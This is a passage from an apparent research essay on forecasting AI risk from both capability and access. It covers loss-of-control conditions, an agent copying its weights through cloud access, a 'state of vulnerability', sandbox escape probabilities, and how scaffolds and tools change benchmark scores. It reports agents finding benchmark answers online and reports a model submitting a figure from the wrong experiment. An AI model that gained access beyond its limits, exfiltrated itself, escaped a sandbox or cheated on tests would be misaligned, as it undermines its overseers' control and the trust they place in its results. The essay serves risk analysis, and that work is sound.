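A usage threshold based on this distinction might require little evidence before the company gives the agent sensor readings, but an outside review before it connects the agent to even one switch. Forecasts would also specify the agent's access. A forecaster could ask when an agent with sensor readings but no control of switches will give better advice than an experienced engineer, rather than when AI will run the grid.

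### Access as a condition for loss of control

Bengio and colleagues give access a similar role. They say a loss of control would require an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. They describe the environment by its criticality (the importance of the systems the AI interacts with), the AI's "access" (meaning its affordances), and the AI's permissions. This closely matches Stix and colleagues' framework, but it isn't independent support, because Charlotte Stix was in the report's writing group.

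Access can affect whether a system is able to copy itself to new computers. An agent that manages a company's rented cloud computers could create new machines or send its own weights elsewhere. A customer service chatbot lacks those opportunities. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to open a cloud account. An agent that already has access to the company's account doesn't need to pass them, so access can make up for a missing capability.

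If a loss of control requires all three conditions, preventing any one of them is enough to avoid it. This is the best reason to concentrate on access, since people can change it directly but struggle to measure capabilities or propensities. However, Bengio and colleagues define the third condition to include access that a system "can gain" later. A deployer therefore has to limit both the access a system starts with and the access it could gain from there.

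Jackson and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the study of risk. They call model capabilities "risk sources, not risks in themselves", though this is their own framing and not a finding of their expert workshop. In cybersecurity, a better model might make each step of an attack more likely to succeed, allow more attacks in the same time, or let less skilled people take part. The damage also depends on the attackers' goals and the targets' defenses, which capability tests don't measure.

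One method they describe combines how often people attempt an attack, the probability that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage if it succeeds. Access affects that probability. Suppose an agent's attack needs four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack works about 6% of the time. If a better model raises each chance to 80%, the attack works about 41% of the time. But if one of the steps needs a network connection that the agent has only a 1% chance of obtaining, the attack works about 0.5% of the time, even with the better model.

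This calculation probably overstates the protection. Jackson and colleagues warn that risk models usually treat such probabilities as independent, though this is rarely justified. Here, the same ability that helps an agent with the other three steps may also help it obtain a connection.

The calculation also doesn't apply when a person carries out the attack and just gives the agent a connection. Conditioning on access therefore suits accidents and loss of control better than deliberate misuse, and it does very little about harms that need only text, such as advice on making a pathogen. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes access among the factors that determine how severe a catastrophe could be, but rejects any universal formula that multiplies it by capability and autonomy. Misuse, for example, can cause severe harm through a system with little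 autonomy.

### Capability and power in forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, apply similar reasoning to timelines. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both transformed society. A central distinction in their work is between an AI system's capability and its power, roughly what it can bring about in the world. According to a summary of an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Kapoor argues that even capable systems gain such power only through human and institutional choices.

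*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the thesis that AI produces benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. It also argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a model can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the effects of AI to arrive gradually even if capabilities keep advancing quickly.

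They divide the process into four stages: new methods give AI new capabilities, companies turn these into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. ChatGPT users could choose "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for almost a year before GPT-5 began selecting them automatically, but hardly anyone did. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Permissions are only part of what holds adoption back in these cases, since ChatGPT's users were already free to choose a better model.

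Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, who in 2021 published predictions for 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say those about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. This is only one forecaster's record, but it fits the idea that capability is easier to predict than what people do with it.

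The data on software development are much better. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and measured how output changed at successive stages. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and also adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

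Their explanation is that human work and AI output complement each other. Somebody still has to review the code and prepare the release. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A while human effort at the next stage stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage initially responds to extra input from the stage before, and σ measures how easily that input can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ were one half, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

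A forecaster who correctly predicted 180% more commits and assumed that releases would grow as fast would have overestimated the growth in releases sixfold. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capabilities and effects, but it is much weaker evidence about permissions. A rule that a person must review an agent's code before it joins the main program is partly a matter of permissions, and a company could drop it. The study didn't compare companies with and without such rules, so it can't show how much of the gap between commits and releases the rules cause.

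Other causes probably matter more. If the code needs checking, removing the rule would shift the work to whoever deals with the faults. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps appeared faster in several large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. Giving the coding agent more access would solve neither problem. The figures also leave out software that companies write for internal use, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

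Slow effects so far don't prove that later effects will be slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by oliviahelens, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor judged in 2025 that AI was nowhere near improving itself. That is harder to maintain given METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. They would reply that their argument doesn't depend on this, because faster research doesn't remove the outside limits. That is true only while people keep those limits in place and AI systems can't get around them.

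### The cost of limiting access

Stix and colleagues concede that limiting a system's access also limits its usefulness. They expect companies and governments to see growing advantages in giving capable systems broad access, including in high-stakes settings. They also think future systems may find ways around the limits or persuade people to relax them, and that society will probably end up in what they call a state of vulnerability, where a single malfunction could lead to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic. They write that keeping AI under control without first giving it the right goals doesn't seem particularly hard.

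Some limits are much more of a burden than others. Having an agent archive email instead of deleting it is almost no trouble. Approving every message takes more work, and the work grows with the agent's ability. If checking a reply takes 20 seconds, a user who gets 30 drafts a day spends ten minutes on them. With an agent good enough to handle 300, the user would spend an hour and 40 minutes. The same limit would then take up much more human attention, and a shortage of that attention already holds back software releases. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push deployers to spend less on safeguards of this kind when they are costly or slow to develop.

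This objection has little force against conditional forecasts, because a forecaster loses nothing by saying what access a prediction assumes. It is more serious for thresholds, because a company forbidden to widen access gives up real benefits, possibly including safety benefits. For example, an agent that controls a grid's switches might isolate a fault faster than any engineer. Denying it that control removes one possible cause of blackouts but may make blackouts from other causes worse. Which effect is larger depends on how reliable the agent is, and the company has to test what the agent can do to find that out.

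## The case for forecasting capability and access together

Suppose a developer finds that its new agent is safe in a sandbox but dangerous with live credentials. A regulator still wouldn't know how worried to be, because the danger depends on whether customers give the agent those credentials. A third approach is to forecast access as well as capability. It treats access as partly a result of capability, since people trust more capable systems with more access, and those systems may be able to gain more access themselves.

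The billing agent shows how trust could grow as a system makes fewer mistakes. If one in five of its fixes is wrong, the company will want an engineer to check each one before it goes live. If only one in 500 is wrong, checking starts to look like a waste of time, and somebody will propose giving the agent the credentials. Bengio and colleagues also write that deployers expect a lasting advantage from adopting AI early. A more capable system presumably offers a larger advantage.

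Greater capability could also make people more cautious. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would stop flying. Companies also have good reason to avoid disasters. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But Carlsmith thinks these incentives work best against systems that misbehave openly. The greater worry is a system that behaves well enough to be useful and get deployed, but seeks power in situations that testing didn't cover. People would then grant access based on the system's apparent reliability, which may differ from its actual reliability.

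### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues argue in detail that access will widen as capability grows. They define a state of vulnerability as one in which a highly advanced AI system has enough capability and access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The definition also covers a system that could obtain the missing access by itself.

The argument for forecasting capability and access together starts from the expectation that AI capabilities, including dangerous ones, will keep improving. Measured trends supported this expectation when the argument was published in 2025, and capabilities have continued to improve since.

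Stix and colleagues then argue that competition and the growing benefits of wide access will erode the limits even if people are careful at first. These are good reasons to expect access to widen somewhat. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that restricting access will eventually become undesirable or too difficult, which they introduce with "we assume".

Society could then reach the state of vulnerability in two ways. People might give an advanced system broad access in a high-stakes setting because they misjudge it, accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, or fear falling behind. Or the system might gain that access itself, for example by exploiting a flaw in its restrictions. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the second route is more speculative, but either route is enough for the argument to hold.

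The trigger would be a malfunction, either misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from what people intended, or a "pure malfunction", in which the system fails for other reasons. As an example of a pure malfunction, Stix and colleagues cite one of OpenAI's early GPT models, which explained the word "distribute" when a user asked about a very rare string of characters. Developers usually learn of such faults only after they occur. Stix and colleagues therefore argue that even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never malfunction.

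The last step, from a possible malfunction to an eventual loss of control, is the weakest. Being unable to prove that a system is safe doesn't show that it will cause a disaster. Stix and colleagues rely here on the precautionary principle, which they take to mean that, given the uncertainty, people should assume a state of vulnerability eventually leads to a loss of control. That may be a sensible rule for deciding what to do, but it isn't a forecast, and they give no estimate of the probability. Their own example also shows that many malfunctions are harmless, whereas the argument depends on a malfunction that makes a system use its access catastrophically.

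They also compare each deployment to a roll of the dice, with a new roll whenever a system's capability or access changes. If each roll had a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance of at least one would exceed 50% after 69 rolls. But if people learned from each deployment and the chance halved every time, starting at 1%, the total chance would never exceed 2%. The argument doesn't establish how quickly safeguards improve as access widens, so it can't show whether a loss of control is likely.

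Stix and colleagues recommend staying out of the state of vulnerability if possible. Otherwise, they would try to keep the loss of control "suspended" indefinitely through testing, monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans. To judge how urgent these measures are, a government needs probabilities over a stated period.

### A worked forecast

Let C be the event that AI reaches a certain level of capability within that period. Let a be the widest access that any deployer grants to a system at that level, and let E be the event of interest, such as a loss of control. Then

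P(E) = P(C) × Σ P(a | C) × P(E | C, a),

where the sum covers every possible level of access. The formula assumes that E can't happen unless AI reaches the capability level.

This approach has precedents. Carlsmith also multiplies conditional probabilities, with deployment as a separate step. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) includes capabilities and affordances among the sources of risk and traces paths from them to harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, it places risks in bands instead of giving each a single probability.

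The probabilities below are illustrative. Suppose P(C) is 0.5, and access can be closed (text only), sandboxed, or open (live credentials and an internet connection). The table compares two forecasts of access. The chance of E at any given access level is the same in both.

| Widest access granted | Probability, first case | Probability, second case | Chance of E with this access | Contribution to P(E), first case | Contribution to P(E), second case |
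|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Sandboxed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Open | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 1.9% | 6.4% |

P(E) more than triples between the two cases, although the capability forecast is the same. If AI were certain to reach the capability level but access stayed as in the first case, P(E) would be only 3.8%.

The same numbers lead to different forecasts under the other two views. Someone who used capability alone and assumed open access would put P(E) at 15%. Someone who conditioned on access would report 0%, 1% and 15% for the three access levels, without saying how likely each level is.

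The access probabilities also need to be conditional on C. Suppose deployers grant access as in the second case if AI reaches the capability level, and as in the first case if it doesn't. The correct P(E) is then 6.4%, but a forecaster who ignored this link would average the two sets of probabilities and get about 4%. If greater capability instead made deployers more cautious, so that the two sets swapped places, the forecaster would still get about 4%, but the correct answer would be 1.9%.

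The example so far depends on sandboxes working. If one in ten fails and in effect gives the system open access, the chance of E with sandboxed access rises from 0.02 to 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.048. In the first case, P(E) then rises from 1.9% to about 2.5%.

The failure rate also depends on how long the agent keeps trying. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models an agent that makes repeated attempts at a task. On each attempt it may finish the task, stop safely, or do something outside its approved limits, which Bouke calls an escape. If none of these happens, it tries again. Let e be the chance of an escape on each attempt, and h the chance that the run ends in any of the three ways. If both stay constant, the chance of an escape within K attempts is

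(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of escape (e = 0.001) and nothing else ends the run, the chance of an escape reaches about 10% after 105 attempts. If the agent also has a 2% chance of finishing or stopping safely on each attempt, the chance of an escape stays below 5%, however long the run could last. Training an agent to give up on impossible tasks can therefore make the same sandbox safer.

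Bouke splits e into the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and the chance that its environment lets the action succeed. The two aren't independent, because what an agent tries depends on its tools and on which earlier attempts failed. So a failure rate measured with one model may not hold for a more capable one.

The main weakness of the joint forecast is that its inputs are poorly known. The example has seven uncertain numbers, including the failure rate, and any of their 21 pairs could be correlated. Jackson and colleagues warn that small changes in poorly known inputs can produce large changes in a risk estimate. They suggest that setting thresholds may require conservative assumptions, while rougher estimates may be enough to compare safeguards. In the version with leaky sandboxes, for example, fixing every sandbox would lower P(E) by about 0.6 percentage points,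 while shifting half the probability of open access to closed access would lower it by 0.75 points. A company could act on that comparison without trusting the total, though it should check that the ranking holds for other plausible inputs.

The formula also leaves out the effect of access on capability. If an AI company lets its agents run more experiments this year, it may have a better model next year. A forecaster could account for this by repeating the calculation for each year and letting access in one year affect capability in the next. This would require still more guesses. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models cover only a single point in time.

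### The most permissive deployer

The formula uses the widest access that any deployer grants, which may be much wider than what a typical company allows. If each of 1,000 deployers independently grants open access with probability 0.001, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, by the same calculation as for the 5,000 companies earlier. For that chance to be 10%, as in the first case, each deployer's probability would have to be about one in 9,500. For the second case, it would have to be about one in 2,000. A survey of a few hundred companies could hardly distinguish between these two probabilities, yet P(E) is more than three times as high in the second case.

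Even well-meaning deployers can produce this result, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, N people each estimate the value of an action to society, and anyone who thinks it is positive goes ahead. The most optimistic estimate therefore determines what happens, even if the average is accurate. The estimates contain random errors with cumulative distribution F, so if the true value V is negative, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one of four people does is about 50%.

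*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that acting only on one's own impression isn't an equilibrium. If somebody else is going ahead anyway, holding back changes nothing. Each person's choice therefore matters only if all the others have held back, and their restraint is evidence that the action is a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss allowing for this evidence, and in one of their examples, four people should each act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 1, instead of above 0. This might work among a few well-informed AI companies, but it is less likely to help with thousands of deployers who mostly consider their own profits and don't know what the others have decided.

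The assumption of independence matters even more. Bouke notes that if N agents each have probability F of escaping, and their behaviour may be correlated, the chance that at least one escapes can be anywhere from F to the smaller of 1 and NF. The same bounds apply to deployers. If each of 1,000 deployers has a 0.1% chance of granting open access, the chance that at least one does could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It would be 0.1% if every deployer used the default settings of the same product, but a change in those settings would then give all 1,000 agents open access at once.

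Many of AI's benefits depend on how much access typical companies grant it, because one enthusiastic company won't noticeably raise a country's productivity. Forecasts of AI's economic effects should therefore use typical access rather than the widest access, which some companies may grant years earlier.

### When a threshold can depend on access

Suppose a developer wants to leave out an expensive safeguard for as long as every deployer keeps the model in a sandbox. This works only if the safeguard is ready before anyone grants wider access. Let L be the time between the first sign that somebody is widening access and the moment the wider access takes effect. Let d be the time it takes to notice that sign, and s the time it takes to add the safeguard. The model then has wide access without the safeguard for a period of

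max(0, d + s − L).

The developer can rely on the sandbox condition if this is zero, which requires L to be at least d + s. For that to hold, the condition must pass three tests.

The condition must be enforceable, because the developer can't count on any warning if customers can ignore it or if the model's weights are public or stolen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, in which Narayanan and Kapoor defend their earlier essay, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. A condition that only one company enforces has the same weakness.

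Outsiders must also be able to observe whether the condition holds. Otherwise d could be indefinitely long, since the developer has a commercial reason not to check carefully. Outsiders would need to know where the copies of a model are and what each can reach. Sharkey and colleagues recommend tracking every copy of a highly capable model, which would show where the copies are but not what they can reach.

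Finally, access must take longer to change than safeguards take to add. Suppose a safeguard takes 180 days to build, somebody notices the change after 30 days, and the lead time before access widens is 14 days. The model would then have wide access without the safeguard for 196 days. If open access carries a 30% chance of E per year, the chance of E during that period is about 17%. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists this kind of mismatch, between a system's safeguards and its actual capabilities or autonomy, among the hazards that could lead to a loss of control. It also lists a system that acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.

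A developer can pass the speed test by slowing the change in access. Sharkey and colleagues propose an audit before any expansion of a system's affordances, and deployment in stages that each begin only if they appear safe. If the audit is binding, access can't widen until the safeguard is ready, so passing the test depends almost entirely on enforcement. The developer could also build the safeguard in advance and leave it switched off, which makes s close to zero but loses much of the saving.

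Some conditions are much better candidates than others:

| Condition | Enforceable? | Observable by others? | Slower to change than safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer keeps its agent in a sandbox | By the customer, but usually not by the developer | Rarely | No, an engineer can change it in minutes |
| An AI company keeps its research agents off part of its network | Yes, if the isolation works | Only if the company lets outsiders check | No, unless a binding review comes first |
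| An electricity company lets an agent read sensors but not operate switches | Yes, if control would require new equipment | Yes, if a regulator inspects the site | Probably, unless a password is enough to give control |

If a condition fails any of these tests, the developer should set the threshold as though the model had the wider access. The restriction may still reduce the risk, but the developer can't treat it as a substitute for the safeguard.

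### Where the three views diverge

The choice among the three views depends largely on three quantities. One is the gain from access, or how much more a system can do when people give it better tools and wider permissions. If the gain were small, the chance of E would be similar at every level of access, and a forecaster could ignore access. In the example, if the chance were 0.30 at all three levels, P(E) would be 15% no matter what access deployers granted.

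P(E) also depends on how reliably the limits hold. If half of the sandboxes failed instead of one in ten, P(E) in the first case would be 4.7%. Bouke found that the environment allowed an out-of-scope effect in 20 of 22 reported incidents, though people are less likely to report an incident in which the limits held.

The third is the speed at which access widens. If the shift from the first case to the second took ten years, developers would have time to add safeguards and revise their thresholds. If it took six months, a threshold based on current access could be out of date before the safeguards were ready. The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are a good reason to expect typical access to widen slowly, but the most permissive deployer could move much faster.

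Conditioning on access works best when the gain is large, the limits are reliable and access widens slowly. If the limits are unreliable or access widens quickly, a joint forecast is more useful because it includes the chance that the condition won't last. If open access were almost certain to follow soon after each new level of capability, the joint forecast would approach 15%, the same as a forecast based on capability alone.

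## How much tools and scaffolds change what a model can do

The gain from access is the easiest of these three quantities to measure, because researchers can run the same model twice and change only what it has to work with. But a reported gain often combines several effects. A better scaffold helps a model organise work it could already attempt. A tool such as a code interpreter lets it run calculations and check its own answers. A network connection lets it look things up and act on other machines, and physical equipment lets it change things outside a computer.

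It matters whether a gain came from a better scaffold or from added access. Anyone can write or download a better scaffold, so a developer should expect its customers to have one. But somebody has to grant a system a network connection, a password or a robot arm.

### Compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such gains on one scale. They reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, including tools, prompts and scaffolds. Five extra points on a maths test may reflect a very different amount of progress from five on a knowledge test, so they asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They called that amount the compute-equivalent gain.

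Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a benchmark without a search engine and p* with one. If a model without the search engine would need training compute C′ to score p*, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound for the gain. One example is Toolformer, a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. On translation, Toolformer didn't improve significantly even though it had a translation tool, so the gain there was about 1.

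Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above five on at least one benchmark, and teaching a model to use one typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. But some used much more compute to run. An agent scaffold called LATS let GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4 on a programming test, which implies a gain of more than ten, but it used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

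These numbers are a poor guide to current models, partly because developers have since trained some of the techniques into the models. In 2023, asking a model to think step by step counted as an enhancement, with a gain of more than nine on many benchmarks. Reasoning models now do this without being asked, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Bengio and colleagues also report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, though they count further training among these techniques, along with scaffolds and tools.

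### What a fair comparison holds fixed

*MedicalHarness* (2026) compares harnesses by testing agents on medical tasks. It keeps the tasks, model version, deadline, random seeds and context window (how much text the model can consider at once) the same. Each harness still has its own prompts, tool formats and retry rules, so even a careful comparison measures the effect of the harness as a whole.

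*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reported 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), the leaderboard's data has since grown to 29,923 runs of 54 models with 13 scaffolds, but many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are still missing because the tests are expensive. If the strongest models tend to be tested with the best scaffolds, comparing scaffolds by their average scores will attribute some of the models' contribution to the scaffolds.

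### Better scaffolds

Two good scaffolds often perform about equally well. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's own scaffolds with two commercial ones on its time horizon tasks. METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again, and GPT-5 with Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI optimise for their own models.

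When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time, and Codex beat Triframe 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, and its time horizon barely changed. The comparison may still underrate the commercial products, since people mostly use them interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

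*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found something similar on 36 tasks in AI research and development. It tested three models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in Claude Code, in each model's own harness and in the open-source harness OpenCode. Each model attempted every task three times. The choice of harness changed a model's score by at most 0.035 when only the best attempt counted, and by up to 0.055 when attempts were averaged, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. The best attempt is closer to what a capability threshold should measure, because a malicious user can keep trying, though the average is more relevant to a company that wants the job done the first time.

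Other comparisons show that changing the scaffold can make a large difference. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 39 tasks that required rerunning the code behind a scientific paper and reporting one of its results. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 37 tasks in Codex but only 20 in CORE-Agent, even though CORE-Agent's developers had written it for an earlier version of the same benchmark. Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent and 36 in Claude Code, though its reasoning settings differed between the two.

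The logs help explain GPT-5.4's result. The model got its answer by looking at a chart in 56% of CORE-Agent runs, compared with 1% of Codex runs. Agents often turned to a chart after giving up on the paper's code, and those attempts succeeded only about half the time.

The 17-task gap is mostly due to a scaffold that suited GPT-5.4 badly, so it is weak evidence of how much an exceptional scaffold could improve on a good one. GPT-5.4 could solve each of the 39 tasks with at least one of the three scaffolds tested, so all of them were among its absolute capabilities, but a tester who had only CORE-Agent would have found 20.

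Switching between respectable scaffolds can also change a model's score by around ten points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. On a smaller software-repair test, Kapoor and colleagues found that a specialised scaffold beat their general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons.

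Averages over many benchmarks make scaffolds look less important. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates a separate effect for each model and each harness, adjusting for benchmark difficulty. The best and worst models differ by 0.451 and the best and worst harnesses by 0.087, about a fifth as much. But this method gives each harness a single average effect, which can hide cases where a harness helps one model and hurts another. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on scientific tasks, and neither harness was consistently better. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

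*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 configurations and links such differences to details of how harnesses handle errors. For example, if a command hangs and the harness has no time limit, the model gets no reply. Small engineering faults like this are easy to fix once somebody notices them.

### Code interpreters and other tools

A tool can help even if it gives an agent no new access. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with a minimal scaffold that let a model use only a command line. The study tested it on ProgramBench, in which an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. The agents had no network access, so they couldn't look anything up.

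Adding four tools for finding, reading, writing and editing files raised the scores of two Chinese models, Qwen3.7-Max by 4.57 percentage points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 3.54. The agents could already do all of this from the command line, so the tools only made their existing access easier to use, which is a gain in skill in the terms used earlier.

Some additions made the agents worse. When Hu and colleagues had the scaffold condense its record of earlier steps, the models read less than half as much text, but their two scores fell by 4.86 and 3.85 points, probably because the models lost details they needed later. The full set of additions still raised the scores by 7.37 and 6.21 points.

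The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving a scaffold for cybersecurity tasks, and the same model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. With the institute's best scaffold, the model reached 25% success using about 13% as many tokens as it used with an unoptimised one. The institute changed the instructions, the command-line tool and the structure of the agent together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

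Developers also publish scores with and without tools. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions meant to be at the limits of human knowledge. R&D World (2026) collected these scores from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI released with their models:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
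| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

The final column shows the share of errors removed, which is the gain divided by the share of questions the model got wrong without tools. GPT-5.5 gained about twice as many points as Mythos 5, but it also had more errors to fix. The share of errors removed varied much less. Part of the remaining difference could come from the two companies' test setups.

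With "tools", Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code, according to a page titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Its scaffold also condensed the record every 50,000 tokens, which let it work through up to three million. The 7.9 points therefore reflect the combined effect of a code interpreter, web access and a scaffold, and possibly of more time spent on each question.

A developer could measure the effects of the two main tools, code and search, by testing the model with neither, with each alone and with both. Together, the tools may add more than the sum of their separate gains, as when a model finds data online and then analyses it with code. A threshold based on testing each tool alone would then be too lax.

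### A live network

Internet access can inflate a model's test score because the answers to many tests are online. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on one benchmark in which agents located the official answers in the published dataset or in a paper. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam and has another model check for cheating. In February 2026, after a better detector flagged three more cases, it lowered Opus 4.6's score on the exam with tools only slightly, from 53.1% to 53.0% (Anthropic, 2026).

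Access to the web can also distract a model from a better method. In one of Nadgir and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.4 found its data folder empty because of a broken link. It searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the link, and submitted a figure from a different experiment. In Codex, the same model ran the code, fixed a crash and got the right answer.

Differences in network tools can also distort comparisons of scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Changing the scaffold moved Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by as much as 28 percentage points. But the baseline scaffold, which scored lowest, used an interactive web browser, while the other two used a search tool and a text editor. The different tools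 may account for some of the gap.

The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The fault mainly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds, so counting the affected runs as failures is probably unfair to them. But excluding those runs could also bias the result if the fault was more common on difficult questions.

For some tasks, internet access gives a model information it can hardly do without. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models learned to find the sequences they needed in online databases, even from general instructions. Without access, they would have had to recall long strings of DNA letter by letter. Even with access, they struggled to join the sequences in the right order.

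None of these scores measures what else an agent could do with network access, such as sending out confidential data or renting a server. A company could reasonably treat network access as one of the riskiest things to grant, even if it adds only a few points to the agent's score.

### Physical equipment

There is much less evidence on physical equipment. Davidson and colleagues describe an early example in which researchers connected several instances of GPT-4 to a liquid-handling robot. If a user asked the system to make ibuprofen, it would search the web, work out a procedure, and write code for the robot and instructions for human assistants. It could also interpret results and detect some faults in its own code.

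This shows that a language model can direct laboratory work, but it doesn't show how much the robot added. The system also had web access, equipment documentation and human help. To measure the robot's contribution, researchers could give the same model the same goal twice, once with the robot and once with a technician carrying out the model's instructions, and compare the success rate, cost and time.

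The main benefit of giving a model access to a lab robot might be speed. Suppose each experiment has a 10% chance of working, so that success takes ten attempts on average. If a technician can run one experiment a week and a robot can run one a day, the expected time falls from ten weeks to ten days, even if the model is no better at choosing experiments. The robot would also let the model learn from its failures sooner, but only if the scaffold passes the results back to the model.

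Specialised software can also provide part of the ability. In the plasmid tests, the models had biology software as well as web search, so their results don't show that the language models could have done the same work alone. A developer setting a threshold should consider whether a likely user could get the same software, which may be easier to obtain than the robot.

People can also do physical work for a model that has no equipment of its own. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The institute also reports that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, although they may have been more persistent.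 Denying a model access to robots therefore gives limited protection when a person is willing to follow its instructions.

### Converting gains into months

A forecaster needs to know how much sooner a tool lets a system reach a given level. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every T months, and the tool multiplies it by g. Ordinary progress would take log₂(g) doublings to produce the same gain, so the tool brings the date forward by

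T × log₂(g) months.

If g is 1.5 and T is 4, the shift is 2.3 months. The table gives other values:

| Gain from the tool | Shift if capability doubles every 4 months | Shift if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.6 months | 1.0 months |
| 1.5 times | 2.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 times | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
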